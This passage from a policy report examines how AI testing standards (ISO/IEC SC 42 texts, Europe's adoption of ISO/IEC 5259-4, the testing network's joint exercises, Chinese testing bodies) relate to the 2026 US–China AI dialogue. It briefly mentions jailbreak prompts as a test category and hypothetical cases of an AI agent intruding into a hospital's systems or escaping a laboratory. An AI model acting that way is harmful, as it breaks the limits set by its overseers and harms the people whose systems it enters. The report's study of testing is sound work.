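Europe has adopted the Chinese-led ISO/IEC 5259-4, as CESI's Fan Kefeng said in the remark that 付 reported. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), records that CEN approved the text on 18 May 2025 "without any modification". The standards bodies of 34 countries, including Britain and Türkiye, had to make it a national standard by that November and withdraw any conflicting standards.

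Fan's description of the text as a technical reference for checking compliance is more doubtful. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, not EU institutions, and a European standard is not automatically a harmonised one. The first standard in support of the AI Act was EN 18286, which came out fourteen months after the European edition of ISO/IEC 5259-4, so the data quality text was not a standard in support of the Act. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, lists a separate European draft on the quality and governance of datasets, prEN 18284, in its July 2026 overview. The Commission requested a harmonised standard on that subject.

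A company may still use ISO/IEC 5259-4 as evidence, and prEN 18284 may yet refer to it. CEN-CENELEC's report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2025) already cites another part of the same series. Fan's statement is therefore fair if "technical reference" means a useful document, but misleading if it suggests that following the standard proves compliance.

The adoption still matters for testing because ISO/IEC 5259-4 covers data for evaluation as well as training, including how to label it. A German laboratory preparing a test set can now follow a standard that has a German number and whose development Chinese experts led. It is one of the few committee texts that could shape the same step of a test in both China and Germany.

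### American and British testers

American law gives SC 42's testing texts little support. Faveri and colleagues found in late 2025 that no federal law or regulation applied to systems such as language models and agents, so there was no federal rule that could cite a standard. Some states have gone further. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, let companies base their risk management on ISO/IEC 42001, among other frameworks, though the state soon began to rework the law. Like the European adoptions, this provision concerned management, not test methods.

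Companies have adopted the management standard voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. But a customer can't use the certificate to compare Claude with a Chinese model.

SC 42 has given the American centre formerly called CAISI and Britain's AISI little help with testing advanced models, because its most relevant drafts are unfinished. The institutes can do their work with their own tools and the testing network's joint guidance.

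Much the same is true of system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. These usually name particular benchmarks and judge the results against the developer's own safety policy. A system card that cited TS 42119-2 would be unusual, and readers would still need the prompts, tools and grading rules to understand its scores.

### What the two records have in common

China and Europe offer the best comparison, because both have formal national or regional standards that correspond to SC 42's texts.

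| Subject | China | Europe | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management systems | GB/T 45081, very probably identical to ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42001 adopted unchanged, but EN 18286 for the AI Act | Process |
| Risk management | GB/T 46347, with the process from ISO/IEC 23894 and its own grading | ISO/IEC 23894 adopted unchanged, but a separate draft for the AI Act | Vocabulary and part of the process |
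| Data quality | Led ISO/IEC 5259-4 | ISO/IEC 5259-4 adopted unchanged, but a separate draft for the AI Act | Process, where companies use it |
| Testing language models | GB/T 45288.2, with no ISO/IEC references | ISO/IEC 23282, still a draft | Some formulas |

China and the West share a fair amount of vocabulary and some processes, mostly for running an organisation, but they do not yet have comparable test results. China and Europe have both departed from the agreed texts. Europe has adopted more SC 42 texts unchanged than China is known to have, but it also wrote its own substitute when the text had legal consequences.

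Machine translation shows how much work remains even where the formulas agree. GB/T 45288.2 and the draft of ISO/IEC 23282 both include the translation metric BLEU. The Chinese standard gives it as:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ *w*ₙ log *p*ₙ)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the model's sequences of length *n* that also appear in the human translation, *w*ₙ is the weight given to that length, and BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. The standard doesn't specify the weights, the longest sequence to count, or what counts as a word in Chinese, which has no spaces between words.

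Two laboratories can apply the same formula to the same sentence and get different scores if they divide the Chinese text differently. Suppose the human translation is 我喜欢红茶 ("I like black tea") and the model writes 我喜欢绿茶 ("I like green tea"). The score is the geometric mean of the share of single units that match and the share of adjacent pairs that match. Laboratory A treats each character as a unit, so four of the five units and two of the four pairs match, and the score is √(0.8 × 0.5), or 63 percent. Laboratory B splits the sentence into three words, so two of the three units and one of the two pairs match, and the score is √(0.67 × 0.5), or 58 percent.

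A committee could settle this with one line on how to divide Chinese text, and ISO/IEC 23282 is the obvious place for such details. If members approve the standard, Europe will probably adopt it, since JTC 21 shares the project. China's choice is harder to predict. It could publish an identical GB/T edition, which would give Chinese and European testers a common method for dozens of language tasks. It could also write a national standard that keeps the framework but replaces the methods, as it did with ISO/IEC 23894.

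## What government testing talks can and cannot do

The case for standards committees rests on the partly outdated premise that governments can't cooperate on testing, so SC 42 has to do it for them. The members of the testing network already run tests together, though China takes no part. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange testing practices too, but in early December there was still no public sign of this.

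### What the testing network does

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name, which drops the word "safety", after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects the group's evolving priorities. The members now describe their subject as the science of measurement.

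In principle, that makes the network easier for China to join, since Chinese and Western experts already discuss measurement in SC 42. But according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre takes part in line with the AI Action Plan, including the plan's aim of countering authoritarian influence. The network seems unlikely to invite China while the US sees it as a way to pursue that aim.

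The members have run three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when summarising a text. The testers learned from this pilot that they had to agree on the exact settings in advance to reproduce each other's results.

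Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. The testers ran more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on two downloadable models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and how often the AI graders agreed with human reviewers varied by language and category. The testers concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions.

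The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The teams were more interested in how to test agents than in which model did best, because nobody had much experience comparing agents across laboratories.

The network's reports on the second and third exercises list nine of its ten members among the participants, all except the United States. No Chinese institute took part, even though two of the ten languages tested were Chinese.

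AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it. Evaluators should also report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, check transcripts for faults and include estimates of uncertainty. They should choose whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, then set up the test to match.

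Some of this, including the estimates of uncertainty, goes further than GB/T 45288.2, China's national standard for testing large models.

The members also listed unsettled questions, and some members have since published answers. Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on biological weapons or cyberattacks. France's institute advises testers with little money to start with light tests and run deeper ones only if they find something. AISI reports that the network will work on agents next.

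These documents are public, so Chinese laboratories could already follow them. But the laboratories have no say in the recommendations and do not take part in the exercises that produce them.

### Who tests models in China

China launched its counterpart to the government institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. The association did not seem equipped to test models itself.

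CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, with its address at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Several members, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, tested models. Some tests checked for output that might damage China's image, while others, much like those at Western institutes, checked whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good these tests were.

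The testing has since become more ambitious, but CnAISDA itself apparently still leaves it to others. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is a first-hand account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Triolo found a network of increasingly specialised organisations where foreign observers had expected a single institute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a testing platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks, and its director presented a system for continuously testing models and agents. Researchers at Tsinghua work on international evaluation standards, and another Beijing institute studies catastrophic risks.

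A Western tester would therefore find many Chinese colleagues to discuss methods with, but no one who can take responsibility for Chinese models as a group. The Shanghai laboratory trains its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models. Triolo saw little public evidence that the laboratory could make Alibaba or DeepSeek hand over a model before release. If China promised to test its models in advance, regulators or developers would have to keep the promise.

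CAICT may be the most useful contact for anyone who wants to connect testing with standards, since it works on both.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The two governments have announced more than they are known to have done.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Status | What is public about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Trade teams discuss AI in New York | Took place | Nothing |
| 25–26 September | Governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Agreement | Nothing specific |
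| 10 November | Bessent speaks in New York | Statement of what he expects | Exchange of practices for testing before release |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Took place | Nothing |
| November | Next session of the AI dialogue | Planned, with no public report that it took place | Nothing |
| Mid-December | Trump and Xi meet in Miami | Planned | Nothing |

The New York talks are the clearest case of officials from both sides discussing AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Bessent the American one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on trade. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent thought the meeting went very well. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) later reported that he hoped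 for agreement on major risks such as runaway agents.

That hope conflicts with what Graylin heard in Shanghai two months earlier from contacts close to Chinese regulators, who still understood safety mainly as control of information. Graylin expected proposals about loss of control over AI to fail, and thought joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse was more likely to succeed. The American side raised loss of control anyway, and Xi has since spoken about it too, though only in general terms.

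The September agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence". The governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Both texts call the November session the "next" exchange, so the governments may count the New York talks as the first.

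Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

China's foreign ministry was supportive but vague in the following weeks. On 28 September its spokesman said China was ready to keep talking to the United States, and in the same answer stressed the UN's central role, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. Ten days later a journalist asked when the dialogue's first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred the journalist to the responsible Chinese authorities, according to 华尔街见闻 (2026), a financial news site.

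Bessent's speech of 10 November went furthest on testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the expectation that the two sides would exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The two delegations could keep this modest promise by presenting guidance each has already published, without running any tests together. Still, the promise was the first public sign that the dialogue might deal with the same subject as SC 42's testing group.

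The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later do not mention testing. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

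The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen found that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The first government dialogue on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not become a regular series. The new dialogue has more political support, because both leaders have endorsed it in person. But it also has to survive the dispute over chips, which *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists among those the summit left open.

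### What each channel can carry

Cooperation on testing can range from using the same terms to letting foreign inspectors examine a model. Some channels can support more of this range than others.

| What the two sides share | SC 42 | Testing network, without China | US–China dialogue and incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Yes, members vote on them | Yes, in its guidance | Needed for incidents, not yet agreed |
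| Methods | Yes, mostly general so far | Yes, including early work on agents | Expected, with no known exchange |
| Test sets | Only what members are willing to publish | Yes, in joint exercises | Possible, but unlikely for dangerous subjects |
| Access to models | No | Downloadable models, and some others | Not announced |
| Results | No | Yes, in joint reports | Not announced |
| Warnings | No | Not its main task | Yes, this is what the channel is for |

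SC 42 is best suited to the work in the first two rows of the table. Anyone can buy its documents, so it can't keep test questions secret, and a developer could train a model on questions in a published standard. Governments can share secrets if they trust each other, but the United States and China do not. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent defended the American lead in AI as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who believes that is unlikely to give Beijing the questions used to test what American models can do.

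Access to models is unequal. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so an American institute can download and test them without asking, as NIST's centre did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese testers have no such access to the leading American models, so Beijing has a reason to ask for access, while Washington has little reason to offer it. This may change if China restricts exports of its most advanced models. Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July that it was considering doing so.

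Results are easier to share than they look. Suppose each government keeps its own secret questions about cyberattacks. Both run their questions on the same three downloadable models and exchange only the scores:

| | American questions | Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 38% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 50% |
| Model 3 | 40% | 62% |

The Chinese questions are easier, and in this simplified example the scores fit a straight line: Chinese score = 14 + 1.2 × American score. China then reports that an unreleased model scored 56 percent on the Chinese questions, which is equivalent to an American score of (56 − 14) / 1.2, or 35 percent. An American official who compared the 56 percent directly with an American model's 45 percent would wrongly conclude that the unreleased model was more capable.

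Examination boards use a similar technique, called equating, to compare different versions of a test. It works only if both sets of questions measure the same skill. Real scores would also scatter around the line. Both sides would have to run the three models with the same tools, number of attempts and grading rules. A standards committee could write those rules down, because doing so would reveal none of the questions.

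The incident channel also depends on common terms. Suppose an agent operated by a Chinese company gets into an American hospital's computers, reads some files and leaves. If Chinese officials count only damage as an incident, they won't report it, and American officials who count any unauthorised access will think China hid something. Participants at the Shanghai conference proposed a common list of incident types, a reporting format and thresholds for urgency. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which the American and Soviet navies reduced dangerous encounters while remaining rivals.

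SC 42 could eventually standardise such a list, but the two governments can't wait three or four years for it. They will probably have to agree on a rough version first and leave the committee to refine it.

### How network methods reach Chinese experts

China is not in the network, but its experts still have some contact with the network's work because several network members also belong to SC 42. Singapore is the best example. Its AI safety institute led much of the joint testing, and Singapore's proposal to SC 42 for TS 42119-8 cites the first two exercises. Once SC 42 accepted the project, Chinese experts could comment on drafts that built on tests China had not taken part in.

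From there a method could reach Chinese laboratories through the mirror committee or a national standard. In the other direction, if a Chinese expert points out that a grading rule fails for Mandarin, the working group has to consider the comment, and Singapore's delegates can take it back to the network. There is no public sign yet that the network has changed its guidance because of a Chinese comment.

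The institutes' code, transcripts and sensitive prompts do not reach the standards committee, and neither does their practical knowledge of how tests go wrong. The process is also slow, with TS 42119-8 unlikely to appear before 2028. By then the network may have several years of experience with agents, which the specification largely leaves out.

The eight points from February 2026 could be written into an international standard with less lost, because they are short and contain nothing secret. For example, a delegate from Singapore, Japan or Britain could propose at the next meeting that TS 42119-8 require an uncertainty estimate with every score. China's delegates would then have to accept a rule that their national standard lacks, or explain why they won't.

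### Do government talks make the committees less important?

If government talks on AI collapsed, SC 42 could replace only a small part of them. It could keep experts in contact and preserve a common vocabulary, but it couldn't warn the US government that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou. Some people hope the committee can stand in for government cooperation when politics makes that impossible. The events of 2026 weaken the premise that politics rules out cooperation, since the governments have talked about AI, but they don't quite refute it, since the governments are not known to have exchanged a test method.

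The opposite view, close to Zhu's prediction, is that committees lose importance once governments negotiate directly. Two governments can settle a procedure in a few weeks if they want to, and can include confidential details. Most of the world's leading developers are in their two countries, so an agreement would cover most of the models that worry testers.

But such a deal would leave out Europe, Japan and South Korea, whose regulators also need to judge American and Chinese models. It would depend heavily on two leaders and could end when either leaves office, whereas the 49 voting members of SC 42 keep working through changes of government. It would also give companies less legal protection, because an engineer who explains an unpublished test at a confidential government meeting may fall outside the American export exemption for standards work.

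Government talks and standards work are better seen as complements. Officials can decide which dangers to test for, what counts as an incident and when to warn each other. Experts in SC 42 can then define the terms and reporting rules in a form that other countries can use. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argues that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Any such duty would need a method for carrying it out. A Chinese commentator, 郭 (2026), in *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展*, hopes that the dialogue will improve systems for assessing risk and help build global rules.

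The weakness of this view is that somebody has to carry the work from one venue to the other. Singapore does this between the network and SC 42, but nobody is known to do it between SC 42 and the US–China dialogue. The most visible negotiators in the AI talks have been Bessent and He, who negotiate over tariffs and farm purchases, while the people who understand test methods work at NIST, CESI and CAICT. Graylin makes the related complaint that the United States has no team able to carry out such a technical arrangement and no political coalition to sustain one. Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word.

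The governments could easily fix part of this by including a few of their SC 42 experts in the delegations, who would know which terms China and the United States have already accepted and which arguments they have already had. If the delegations include only trade officials and diplomats, "best practices" is likely to remain undefined.

### A possible venue in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai, may also become a venue for AI testing standards. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil are among the reported founders, but no major Western democracy signed. The organization's programme so far mostly covers training and infrastructure for developing countries.

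Graylin suspects that China wants to use the organisation to set standards before the UN can agree on anything binding, but considers the organisation's actual programme compatible with the UN's, and therefore recommends that Western countries take part in any technical work it does on evaluation. Without those countries, the organisation can't bring Chinese and Western testers together, though it could still affect them indirectly. If it teaches governments to use SC 42's testing texts, more countries will have a reason to want those texts to be good. If it promotes a separate Chinese method, a developer that sells in both Indonesia and Germany may have to test the same model twice.
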